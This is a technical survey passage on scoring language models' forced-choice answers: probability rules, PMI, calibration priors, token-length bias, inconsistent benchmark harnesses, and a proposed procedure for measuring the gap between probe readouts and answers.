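When the two rules that use a prior share the same neutral input, the divided geometric mean equals $e^{\mathrm{PMI}/n}$, so the rules can disagree only when the question makes both answers more likely or both less likely. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) introduces LL-Rank, a method for ranking medical diagnoses that likewise compares each diagnosis's score per token with and without the patient's report.

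The product rule fails when one answer is the beginning of another. "I do not" can never be more probable than "I do", because writing it requires writing "I do" first. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, avoid this by including the probability that the model ends its reply after the answer. They also test a rule that renormalises over the permitted tokens wherever the answers branch. In the example, B's second token is the only one permitted at that point, so the rule gives A 0.43 and B 0.57, which matches first-token scoring.

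### Surface form competition

Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different spellings partly remedies what Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. A model divides its probability among all the strings that express an idea, but the evaluator usually looks up only one of them. When Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "U.S. of A." a lower one.

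*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition cannot change the result if all the other strings together have less probability than the difference between the top two options. Under the product rule, A leads B by 0.06 and the other strings have a total probability of 0.46, so competition could change the result here, as the lower-case spelling of B showed. If A and B together had 99% of the probability, competition could change the result only when they were within one percentage point of each other.

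Lovering and colleagues therefore check how much probability a model assigns to the candidate answers before they interpret it. On questions about drawing coloured marbles, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B assigned 38% of its probability to the two colours, and the instruction-tuned version assigned 80%. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 39% and 99%. So this kind of competition is mainly a problem for base models and for prompts that do not make clear which answers are allowed.

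Holtzman and colleagues tested domain-conditional PMI on 16 sets of questions. It was the best rule, or tied for best, on 62.5 to 86.7% of them, depending on the model. The table shows accuracies for the largest GPT-3 on five of the sets.

| Questions | Product | Average per token | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| TREC (type of question) | 47.2% | 25.4% | 58.4% |
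| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy (easy science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| BoolQ (yes/no about a passage) | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.0% |

Each rule works best on some tests, and the choice of rule can change the same model's score by as much as 33 points, as it does on TREC. Some researchers now choose the rule separately for each test. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), for example, uses PMI for OpenBookQA and normalises by the number of characters for HellaSwag.

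It is less clear that competition explains the gains from PMI. To test this, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, which are about causes and effects, so that the model scored the same string after each of two different openings. If competition explained the gains, the product rule should then have improved, because only one string was left to score. Across the four sizes of GPT-3, the product rule's accuracy changed by −1.6 to +1.0 points, while PMI had beaten it by 1.2 to 6.0 points on the original questions. PMI may be correcting mainly for how common an answer is.

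### Yes and no in different languages

The words for yes and no often differ in token count, and the size of the difference depends on the language and the tokenizer. Google's ByT5 models treat each byte of text as a token, so a word's token count is the number of bytes in its UTF-8 encoding.

| Language | Yes | Tokens | No | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | 3 | no | 2 |
| German | *ja* | 2 | *nein* | 4 |
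| French | *oui* | 3 | *non* | 3 |
| Russian | *da* | 4 | *net* | 6 |
| Chinese | *shi* | 3 | *fou* | 3 |
| Japanese | *hai* | 6 | *iie* | 9 |
| Korean | *ye* | 3 | *aniyo* | 9 |
| Hindi | *haan* | 9 | *nahin* | 12 |

The counts for the last five languages are for words written in each language's own script. Models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 merge frequent byte sequences into longer tokens, so they need at most this many tokens and usually far fewer. English "Yes" and "No" are one token each in most models, but many tokenizers probably split the equivalents in some other languages, as Yeom and colleagues found for "true" and "false".

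The product rule does not necessarily penalise a longer word. After the first letters of *nein*, the remaining ones are almost certain, so multiplying by their probabilities changes little. The geometric mean is a bigger problem because it can favour the longer word. Suppose each letter is a token, the first token of *ja* has a probability of 0.55, the first token of *nein* has 0.40, and every later token has 0.99. The model would write *ja* about 54% of the time and *nein* about 39%. The geometric means are 0.74 for *ja* and 0.79 for *nein*, so length normalisation reverses the answer.

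*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) describes both problems as label length bias. When Llama 3.1 8B sorted questions by topic, it chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" too often under the product rule. It chose "Business & Finance" too often under the geometric mean, because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &". The same label can also differ in length between models. The labels in one test averaged 2.75 tokens in Llama 3.1 and 3.10 in Mistral 7B.

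*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found the opposite bias, towards longer options, in models that answer questions about images. PMI and length normalisation both helped when the shorter option was right and hurt when the longer one was. In four comparisons, PMI changed the average by between −1.95 and +0.5 points.

### Two meanings of calibration

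Researchers call dividing by a prior "calibration". The word has a different meaning in "calibration error", described earlier, where a calibrated model's answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

Dividing by a prior is largely independent of calibration. It aims to remove a preference for certain strings and can change which answer scores highest, while calibration matches probabilities to success rates and can leave every answer unchanged. In Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's tests, dividing the geometric mean by a prior raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score by almost nine points, but the calibration error only fell from 0.135 to 0.133.

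A confidence measure with a low calibration error also doesn't necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones well. Cook and Song compared several confidence measures on five classification tests and reported averages for nine models. The calibration error was 0.150 when the models rated their own confidence in words after answering, and 0.223 when confidence was the product of token probabilities. But the product separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUC of 0.764 compared with 0.636.

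Lovering and colleagues use "calibrated" in yet another way, for probabilities that match the chances described in the prompt. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones in a bag, GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, although the correct figure is just over 50%. This is a strict standard for a forced-choice test, where the best a model can do is name the likelier colour every time.

### Normalised contextual calibration

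Contextual calibration, the original method of dividing by a content-free prior, comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). It deals with single tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense extended it to longer labels as follows:

1. Calculate the geometric mean of each label's token probabilities after the real input.
2. Do the same after five neutral inputs (an empty string, a space, "N/A", a mask placeholder and "Lorem ipsum") and average the results for each label.
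3. Divide the score from step 1 by the average from step 2 and choose the label with the highest result.

They tested this on eight classification sets with 4 to 150 labels, using five models and five worked examples per prompt. They measured macro-F1, which weights every label equally, however rare. The gain over the second-best method was 6.9 to 8.8 points. They report an average gain of 7.6, but the differences between their listed scores average 7.9. The table shows macro-F1 for Llama 3.1 8B.

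| Test | Labels | Product | Geometric mean | Product divided by prior | Geometric mean divided by prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| SST-5 (film reviews) | 5 | 42.3 | 38.6 | 23.9 | 38.2 |
| DBpedia (kinds of thing) | 14 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 1.0 | 92.5 |
| Banking77 (bank customers' requests) | 77 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 0.1 | 59.5 |
| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 150 | 55.9 | 64.1 | 1.0 | 73.1 |
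| All eight | | 54.2 | 54.7 | 15.4 | 63.5 |

Dividing the product by a prior without normalising for length performed very badly on the larger sets, because small differences compound. If each token of a 100-token label is 10% more probable after the real input than after the neutral one, the ratio for the whole label is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense show this by adding a long passage from Dickens as an extra label for a product review. The unnormalised method gave the passage 99% of the probability, while their own method gave 81% to "very positive", the correct label.

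Their method did worse than the product on AG News and SST-5. They suggest that the five worked examples had already shown the model every label, making the correction unnecessary. This explanation fits SST-5, where the method helped all five models when the prompt contained no examples. It fits AG News less well, because the method still lowered accuracy for two of the five models without examples.

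The neutral inputs may be part of the problem. With the prior estimated from real inputs instead, as *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) had proposed, Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.8 on AG News and 49.5 on SST-5. The loss on AG News shrank to a small deficit against the plain geometric mean, and the SST-5 score was seven points higher than with the product.

The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions, where they scored the text of each option without listing the options in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.9 with the product, 47.2 with the geometric mean and 51.9 with their method. They did not test the method on hidden states or on the readout-output gap.

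Cook and Song found that the choice of rule hardly mattered. With plain-text answers, the product, the geometric mean and four variants of these rules each had an average accuracy of 0.723. Cook and Song did not divide by a prior. Their tests included SST-5, Banking77 and CLINC150, so the data cannot explain why their results differ from those of Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. The difference probably comes from the prompts, because Cook and Song listed the permitted labels in every prompt and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense deliberately left them out. A prompt that ends "Answer Yes or No" resembles Cook and Song's. Its labels are also few, short and all visible, much like those in the two tests where normalised calibration made results worse.

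The rule did matter in one of Cook and Song's conditions. When the models had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, the geometric mean lowered accuracy from 0.713 to 0.681. Replacing the labels with single letters avoids differences in label length, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

### What a fixed prior can change

With only two answers, the effect of a prior is simple. For item $i$, let $d_i$ be the log-odds of Yes over No:

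$$d_i = \log P_i(\text{Yes}) - \log P_i(\text{No})$$

If the neutral input gives Yes a probability of $q_{\text{Yes}}$ and No a probability of $q_{\text{No}}$, dividing by these priors changes the log-odds to

$$d_i' = d_i - \log\frac{q_{\text{Yes}}}{q_{\text{No}}}$$

The last term is the same for every item, so a fixed prior only moves the cut-off. The model now answers Yes when $d_i$ is above that constant instead of above zero. The ranking of the items doesn't change, so the AUC stays exactly the same.

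Length normalisation is different. The score becomes

$$\frac{\log P_i(\text{Yes})}{n_{\text{Yes}}} - \frac{\log P_i(\text{No})}{n_{\text{No}}}$$

If both answers have $n$ tokens, this is $d_i/n$, which changes neither the ranking nor any answer. If the lengths differ, the ranking can change. Here are two items, with a one-token answer A and a two-token answer B:

| Item | Probability of A | Probability of B | Log-odds | Length-normalised difference |
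|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.22 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 | −0.80 |

The preference for A is stronger on item 2 than on item 1 by log-odds, but weaker after normalisation. The order reverses only because A and B have a combined probability of 54% on item 1 and 15% on item 2. If their total were the same on every item, B's probability would fall whenever A's rose, and the ranking of items could not change. So for an instruction-tuned model that puts nearly all its probability on the two answers, even unequal length normalisation mostly just moves the cut-off.

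Moving the cut-off can still improve accuracy substantially. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) compared three ways of estimating the correction on yes/no questions. They added together the probabilities of "Yes" with and without a leading space. The first method uses neutral inputs, the second uses the average over a batch of real questions, and the third, their own, uses the average over 100 labelled questions balanced between Yes and No. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy and the change from each correction, in percentage points.

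| Questions | Version | Uncorrected | Neutral inputs | Batch | Balanced labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (bAbI) | Base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Arithmetic | Base | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 78.8% | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
| Properties of things (COMPS) | Base | 79.0% | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 |
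| | Instruction-tuned | 86.3% | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The labelled-set correction subtracts a constant, so its 28.9-point gain on bAbI must come entirely from a better cut-off between Yes and No. The base model's scores already separated most of the Yes items from the No items. The correction based on neutral inputs gained less than half as much, so it put the cut-off in the wrong place.

On BoolQ, by contrast, domain-conditional PMI scored between 53.5% and 61.0% for the three smaller versions of GPT-3, below the 62.2% that a model would get by always answering Yes. The prior for a yes/no question is fixed, so PMI can only move the cut-off between the two answers, and these models' probabilities held little information about which answer was right. Holtzman and colleagues think the questions were too hard for these models.

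### Calibration and the readout-output gap

A fixed prior could correct any part of the gap between a probe and a Yes/No answer that comes from a bad cut-off, but not any part that comes from poor ranking. Ding and Zhang report how often each model answered Yes in their main experiment, which is enough to calculate the most that any fixed prior could have achieved.

Qwen2.5 7B answered Yes to 56 of the 80 items, and 27 of those answers were right. In the best case, all 27 had higher log-odds than the 29 wrong ones. Raising the cut-off would then remove every wrong Yes and keep every right one. The only errors left would be the 11 wrong No answers, so the model would get 69 of the 80 items right. The table gives the same calculation for other models. For two of them, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 32B, the best case comes from lowering the cut-off.

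| Model | Right Yes answers | Wrong Yes answers | Accuracy | Highest accuracy with any fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11 | 23 | 37.5% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27 | 29 | 50.0% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 | 32 | 52.5% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6 | 9 | 48.8% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 36 | 38 | 50.0% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 38 | 42 | 47.5% | 100% |

These figures are upper bounds, and the true values are probably much lower. The probes scored 0.97 or more, so if the probes and the answers had the same labels, which is doubtful, calibration could not have closed the gap for the 0.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B models. For the other two models, the answer counts are not enough to tell whether it could have.

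Ding and Zhang did try two corrections on Qwen2.5 7B, both of which use the log-odds $d$. Temperature scaling divides them by a constant $T$, and Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a d + b)}}$$

Temperature scaling changes confidence but never the answer, because $d/T$ has the same sign as $d$. It therefore cannot change Δ. The best temperature found was 20, the limit of the search, which turns a confidence of 98% into 55%. A fit ends up there when high confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right, or goes with wrong answers, as it did for this model on the anti-commonsense items.

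Platt scaling can change answers because it moves the cut-off to $-b/a$. The fitted slope was about 1.7 million, which turns the curve into a step at log-odds of about −6.15. The model's answer would then count as Yes whenever Yes had more than about 1/470 of the probability of No. Ding and Zhang call this fit degenerate and explain that their calibration items were perfectly separable. They report in the main text that the result stayed close to the original failure, and in the appendix that the share of Yes answers rose.

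They treat the fit as an artefact, but its meaning depends on the calibration items. If these included both Yes and No items, perfect separation by log-odds would show that the output ranked them correctly and only the cut-off was wrong. If they were all Yes items, separation would mean nothing. The same is true of the four answer wordings, because Yes was always right and a large enough shift towards Yes would give any of them a perfect score.

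An evaluator could estimate a separate prior for each item by asking the same question without the text that supplies the evidence, then subtract those log-odds from the log-odds with the text. If a model answers No because that is the everyday belief, the subtraction would remove the effect of that belief, which no fixed prior can do. This would directly test Ding and Zhang's explanation. They don't report trying it, and they leave a fully calibrated procedure for longer answers to future work.

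### A procedure for scoring forced choices

The evidence supports a cautious order of work for an evaluator who has access to the probabilities:

1. Check the answer words in the model's own tokenizer and prefer pairs of single tokens. If one answer is the beginning of another, include the probability that the reply ends.
2. Add up the spellings of each answer, using a list fixed in advance, and report how much probability the two answers hold together.
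3. Report the uncorrected product and the AUC of its log-odds. For single tokens the product is the same as first-token scoring.
4. Estimate a new cut-off from labelled items, balanced between Yes and No, that are not in the test. Report the corrected accuracy next to the uncorrected one.
5. If the answers differ in length, repeat the analysis with geometric means and count how many verdicts change.
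6. Apply temperature scaling only if the probabilities themselves matter, and fit it on separate items.

To measure a readout-output gap, the evaluator can use the probe's training items in step 4. The probe learns its cut-off from labelled examples, and the model's answers should have the same advantage. The evaluator has to repeat step 4 for each wording because corrections rarely transfer. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both accuracy and bias. Only 10.4% of transfers between prompts succeeded, 10.4% between models and 21.9% between sets of questions.

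Without labelled items, the evaluator has to use a batch average or a neutral input. A batch average assumes that answers are roughly balanced, so on a test where Yes is always right, it would change about half of a perfect model's answers to No.

A neutral input has a deeper problem, because it may not be neutral. *Calibrate Before Use* tried several on a film-review test where uncorrected accuracy was 66.5%. The word "the" gave 69.1%, "N/A" gave 74.2%, "abc" gave 77.5%, and an average of three inputs gave 79.0%. On a news test, "abc" was the worst choice. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the test's own texts, so that the input at least resembles the real ones:

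$$\bar P(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y \mid \text{random text}_j)$$

If a yes/no prompt asks whether a text supports a claim and the text is empty, No is the correct answer. A high prior for No may then reflect the correct answer rather than a preference for the word, and dividing by it would shift the scores towards Yes on every real item. A single prior also cannot separate the effects of verdict, word and position, so the evaluator would still need to vary the keying and the order of the options.

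## Why there is no common procedure and what one would specify

No procedure of this kind is in general use. Evaluators have scored MMLU, a 57-subject exam, in incompatible ways even though they all used the same questions, options and correct answers.

### Three scores for one model

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face, the company behind the leaderboard, ran eight models through three programs to find out why. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes what each program counted as the model's answer:

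- The original code, from the exam's authors, compared the probabilities of the letters A to D and took the highest.
- HELM, from Stanford University, had the model write its answer and gave no credit for anything but the correct letter.
- The evaluation harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of a letter and the text of the option. The leaderboard used this program.

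| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower under the harness than under the original code and lost first place. It went from leading Falcon 40B by 8 points to trailing it by 4. But the harness raised the score of GPT-NeoX 20B, which did barely better than chance (25%) when only letters counted and reached 33% under the harness, where the option text counted too. GPT-NeoX 20B could therefore probably pick out some correct answers by their text but not by their letter.

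The original code and HELM agreed to within 2.5 points on all eight models, even though only HELM could penalise a model for writing something other than a letter. All three programs put five solved examples in the prompt, which probably taught the models to reply with a letter. The harness also left out the line that names the exam subject, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole difference in scores. Volunteers later changed the harness to match the original code.

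*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected published scores for ARC-Challenge, a school science test. Llama 2 13B's scores in five publications ranged from 48.8% to 67.6%. Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's documentation, although both sources described the test as ARC-Challenge with 25 examples. The leaderboard scored the text of each option without showing the model the list of options, while Meta showed the list and scored the letters. Llama 3 8B was about level with Llama 2 13B (59.4%) on the leaderboard, but 11 points ahead of it in Meta's figures.

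Outsiders also often cannot repeat the tests that companies report for closed models. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) tested 25 models with standard prompts. All eight closed models scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower than their developers had reported, while 13 of the 17 open models scored slightly higher. Companies may have chosen prompts that suited their models. For example, Google announced a score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra using a special reasoning method and compared it with GPT-4's score from ordinary prompts. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with ordinary prompts.

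### What the software does now

The harness now offers the choice openly. EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats* lists four built-in ways to run the same set of questions:

| Format | What the model sees | What the program scores |
|---|---|---|
| mcqa | Question and lettered options | Probability of each letter |
| cloze | Question only | Probability of each option's text |
| generate | Question and lettered options | The letter at the end of a written reply |
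| cot | Question and a request to reason step by step | The final answer in a written reply |

In the EleutherAI harness, the user selects a format by adding a suffix to the name of the test, so "MMLU, run with the EleutherAI harness" no longer identifies a procedure unless the report includes the suffix. Users can also change the answer labels, the separators and the words that introduce the answer. No format setting reverses the order of the options or the keying of the question, so an evaluator has to build those versions separately. For written replies, the software applies filters to extract the answer. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* treats this as a separate, optional step, so two evaluators can use the same format and still extract different answers from the same reply.

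Two other shared reference points from 2023 have stopped growing. HELM has accepted no new features and added no evaluations to its leaderboards since June 1, 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Hugging Face has archived the Open LLM Leaderboard after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

### Why evaluators do it differently

There is no common procedure partly because no single format suits every model. Gu and colleagues followed OLMo 7B through its training. Early on, it did no better than chance on MMLU when it had to choose a letter, but scoring the option texts already showed some knowledge. After about 400 billion tokens, it began to handle the letter format, which gave the higher score from then on. For a strong base model, the difference can be very large. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with option texts. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025)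 report that small models and models without instruction tuning often fail to produce the right letter even when they can pick out the right text.

Instruction-tuned models add further complications. Claude 3 answered the standard prompt in full sentences, so Mai and Liang had to add "Answer with only a single letter" for that model alone. They used written letters rather than probabilities because Anthropic's interface did not return probabilities.

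Tokenizers and languages cause trouble even when an evaluator tries to neutralise them. EleutherAI avoids dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, because that number depends on the tokenizer. The harness divides by the number of bytes instead. But "yes" has three bytes and "no" has two, so this favours "yes". If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.35 and "no" 0.45, the scores are

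$$\frac{\ln 0.35}{3} = -0.35, \qquad \frac{\ln 0.45}{2} = -0.40$$

and "yes" wins, although both words are single tokens and needed no correction. Gu and colleagues noticed the same effect on BoolQ, where some models did slightly better with character normalisation only because "yes" is the longer word.

Multilingual tests also differ in the answer words they use. Yeom and colleagues kept "True" and "False" in English whatever the language of the question, Moore and colleagues used option letters, and Huang, Lu and Cai used each language's own words for yes and no. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, but a difference between their results could come from the answer words rather than the languages.

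The most basic reason there is no common procedure is that evaluators want to know different things. To measure knowledge, they will look for the format in which the model does best, but they have to read written replies if they want to know what users will see. For opinions, it is debatable whether to force a choice at all.

### Forced choices in tests of opinion

The Political Compass Test asks respondents whether they agree with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and offers four answers, none of them neutral. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 studies that had given the test to language models. Ten used prompts designed to make the model pick an option, often without publishing the exact wording. Eight did not report settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each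 token. Only three checked whether the results held when the prompt changed.

Röttger and colleagues then tested ten models of the time. Without a forcing instruction, four gave no usable answers, a fifth gave only one, and the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave usable answers for 75.8% of the propositions. Different instructions worked on different models. Llama 2 obeyed a plain request to answer only with the label but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. GPT-4 rarely chose an answer under any of the prompts. A study that drops unusable answers would therefore base its results on a different set of propositions for each model and instruction.

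Wording also affected the answers of models that complied. Röttger and colleagues kept the forcing instruction fixed and rephrased only the opening question, for example asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Across ten versions, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14. These models are old, so the figures describe how unreliable the method was in early 2024 rather than how current models behave.

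Reporting has improved little since then. *GYROval* (2026) reviews fourteen tests of models' values or cultural outlook and finds that only three give any statistic on whether their results repeat. To address this, it gives 20 models two-option scenarios and tests 11 of them in Russian as well as English. Absolute scores changed by more than 20% of the scale between conditions, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. The ranking therefore seems safer to report than any one model's score.

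### Reporting and official guidance in 2026

The problem extends beyond opinion questions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models into one database. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Some missing settings may be in papers or code repositories that the database does not cover, so the 96.5% figure probably overstates how much evaluators withheld.

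The US standards agency NIST published draft guidance on automated tests of language models, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the guidance as voluntary and describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance recommends that evaluators always grade outputs in the same way, but that they decide whether to use the same prompts based on their aim, since a prompt that works badly for a model shows little about what the model can do. It also recommends choosing the number of items with a power calculation, keeping full logs,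 and adjusting prompts using items that are not in the final results.

These principles do not prescribe a format, and they leave the choice of answer words to the evaluator. The guidance also excludes tests of how models tend to behave, so it gives little help with questions about values. A later NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), moves further from a single procedure by helping organisations design assessments for their own needs.

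### One format or several

OLMES is the most fully specified attempt at a common format for multiple-choice tests. It fixes the prompt, five hand-picked examples and the scoring rule for each of ten tests, and Gu and colleagues published these choices with their reasons. Anyone who follows it can compare their score directly with earlier OLMES scores without rerunning the other models. A fixed format also prevents evaluators from trying several formats and reporting the most flattering result. However, OLMES covers only base models and leaves written replies and reasoning to future work.

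Its weakness shows when we split the score of model $m$ in format $f$ into parts:

$$S_{mf} = \mu + a_m + b_f + c_{mf}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how good the model is, $b_f$ is how easy the format is for all models, and $c_{mf}$ is how well the format suits that particular model. Comparing two models in one format removes $b_f$ but leaves the difference between their $c$ terms. In Hugging Face's comparison, that difference changed by almost 12 points between the original code and the harness, enough to reverse the order of LLaMA 65B and Falcon 40B. A fixed format makes such a comparison repeatable, but each repetition would have the same bias.

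Gu and colleagues partly avoid this by running both letters and option texts and keeping the higher score. If a model is equally good in both formats, the expected gain from chance on 1,000 items is at most 0.9 points, far less than the 25 points between Llama 3 70B's two scores. The rule is sensible for measuring knowledge but wrong for measuring consistency, because it discards the lower score and with it the evidence that the format mattered.

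They also decline to correct for a preference between "yes" and "no", because they argue that a model should be able to produce such common words unaided. That makes sense if the score is meant to include the ability to express an answer. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model had the right answer but favoured one word needs the corrected score as well.

Using several formats lets the reader see how far a result depends on the choice of format, and it need not take much more compute. *GYROval* describes PromptEval, a method that estimated how a model's MMLU scores would vary over 100 prompt templates with about as much compute as two ordinary runs. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates differed by about 10% on average, but rankings averaged over all subjects hardly changed. So a change of format may undermine a claim about one subject while leaving a broad ranking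 intact. Repeating the same prompt is a poor substitute for varying the format. In another analysis that *GYROval* cites, going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

A reported spread depends on which formats the evaluator includes. Adding formats can widen the range between the best and worst scores but never narrow it, and one badly designed format can account for most of the range, as Hua and colleagues found with a poor scoring rule. Averaging across formats can also combine measurements that have little in common. *GYROval* reports that another project, STONIC, refused to pool its formats, and that models' answers to a values questionnaire correlated at only 0.04 with the values in their free-text responses.

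The dispute matters less for consistency than it seems, because evaluators cannot tell from a single format whether a verdict depends on the wording. They could standardise a small set of wordings, publish it in advance, score all the answers by one rule, and report the result for each wording separately. Anyone who needs one number for a ranking could use the result from a wording named before the test.

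### A minimum procedure

The following steps would be enough to compare answer wordings and measure the readout-output gap for each one. The causal questions from Ding and Zhang's experiment serve as the example.

1. **Balance the right answers.** Ask each text's question in both directions ("does c cause e?" and "does e cause c?"), so that the affirmative answer is right half the time. Vary which term the text names first.
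2. **Vary keying and order.** Ask whether the claim is right and whether it is wrong, with the options in both orders. For A and B, also swap the verdict that each letter stands for. Leave out negative questions.
3. **Use native answer words.** Have native speakers choose the words that people would use to answer that question, and have them check the translated texts.
4. **Audit the tokens.** For every model, list the tokens of each answer exactly as they follow the prompt, including any leading space. OLMES puts a space before each option letter so that the letter in the list and the letter in the answer are the same token.
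5. **State the scoring rule before the test.** Use the same rule for every wording. Save a written reply too, to check that it gives the same verdict.
6. **Refit the probe for each wording.** Train it on some texts and test it on others, with all versions of a text on the same side of the split. Score the probe and the model against the same correct answers, then test each probe on the other wordings.
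7. **Publish every item.** Each row should give the text, direction, keying, order and wording, along with the correct answer, the model's probabilities and reply, and the probe's score.

Each text needs eight prompts for each of Yes/No, True/False and a Chinese pair, and sixteen for A/B because of the extra swap, which makes 40 prompts per text. For 630 texts that is 25,200 prompts, which is manageable for a 7-billion-parameter model that processes each prompt once and writes only a word or two.

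Step 6 requires both a refitted probe and a transferred one. If a frozen probe like Ding and Zhang's fails on a new wording, we can't tell from that failure whether the information is gone or has moved to another direction.

Closed models rule out some of these steps.

| Part of the procedure | Open weights | Hosted, with token probabilities | Hosted, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answers, keyings, orders, native words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
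| Written replies for every item | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token audit | Yes | Only with a public tokenizer | Only with a public tokenizer |
| Difference between the two answers' scores | Yes | If the service returns both answers | Rough estimate from repeated replies |
| Probe and Δ | Yes | No | No |

An outside evaluator can therefore measure the consistency of a closed model's verdicts, but only the company, or someone it gives access to the weights, could measure the model's readout-output gap.

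Repeated replies are a weak substitute for the model's answer probabilities. The share of Yes in 20 replies has a standard error of up to 0.11. Hosted models can also give different replies to identical prompts, even at a temperature of zero, because the service processes requests in batches that vary. *GYROval* cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one open model, with the same prompt and a temperature of zero, produced 80 different texts. Evaluators should therefore run one wording twice and check that answers differ more often between two wordings than between two runs of the same wording.

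### How many items

Only the items on which two wordings disagree show which one is more accurate. Let $\psi$ be the share of items that one wording gets right and the other gets wrong, and let $\delta$ be the difference in accuracy. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of items is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

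Suppose the wordings disagree on 20% of items and differ in accuracy by 5 points. Then one wording alone is right on 12.5% of items and the other alone on 7.5%. The formula gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.447 + 0.84 \times 0.444\right)^2}{0.0025} \approx 630$$

With 630 items, we would expect about 79 disagreements in favour of one wording and 47 in favour of the other. With 80 items, we would expect about 10 and 6, which is hard to distinguish from chance. A test with 80 items would detect the 5-point difference less than one time in five, and would need a difference of about 14 points to reach 80% power.

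| Items on which the wordings disagree | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 80 |
| 20% | 630 | 150 |
| 30% | 940 | 230 |
| 40% | 1,250 | 310 |

Four wordings make six pairs. If the evaluator tests all six and divides the 5% significance level by six to limit false alarms, the number of items needed rises from 630 to about 970. Comparing gaps instead of accuracies also takes more items, because the probes can disagree too. If two refitted probes are equally accurate but disagree on 4% of items, independently of the model's answers, the number needed rises from 630 to about 750.

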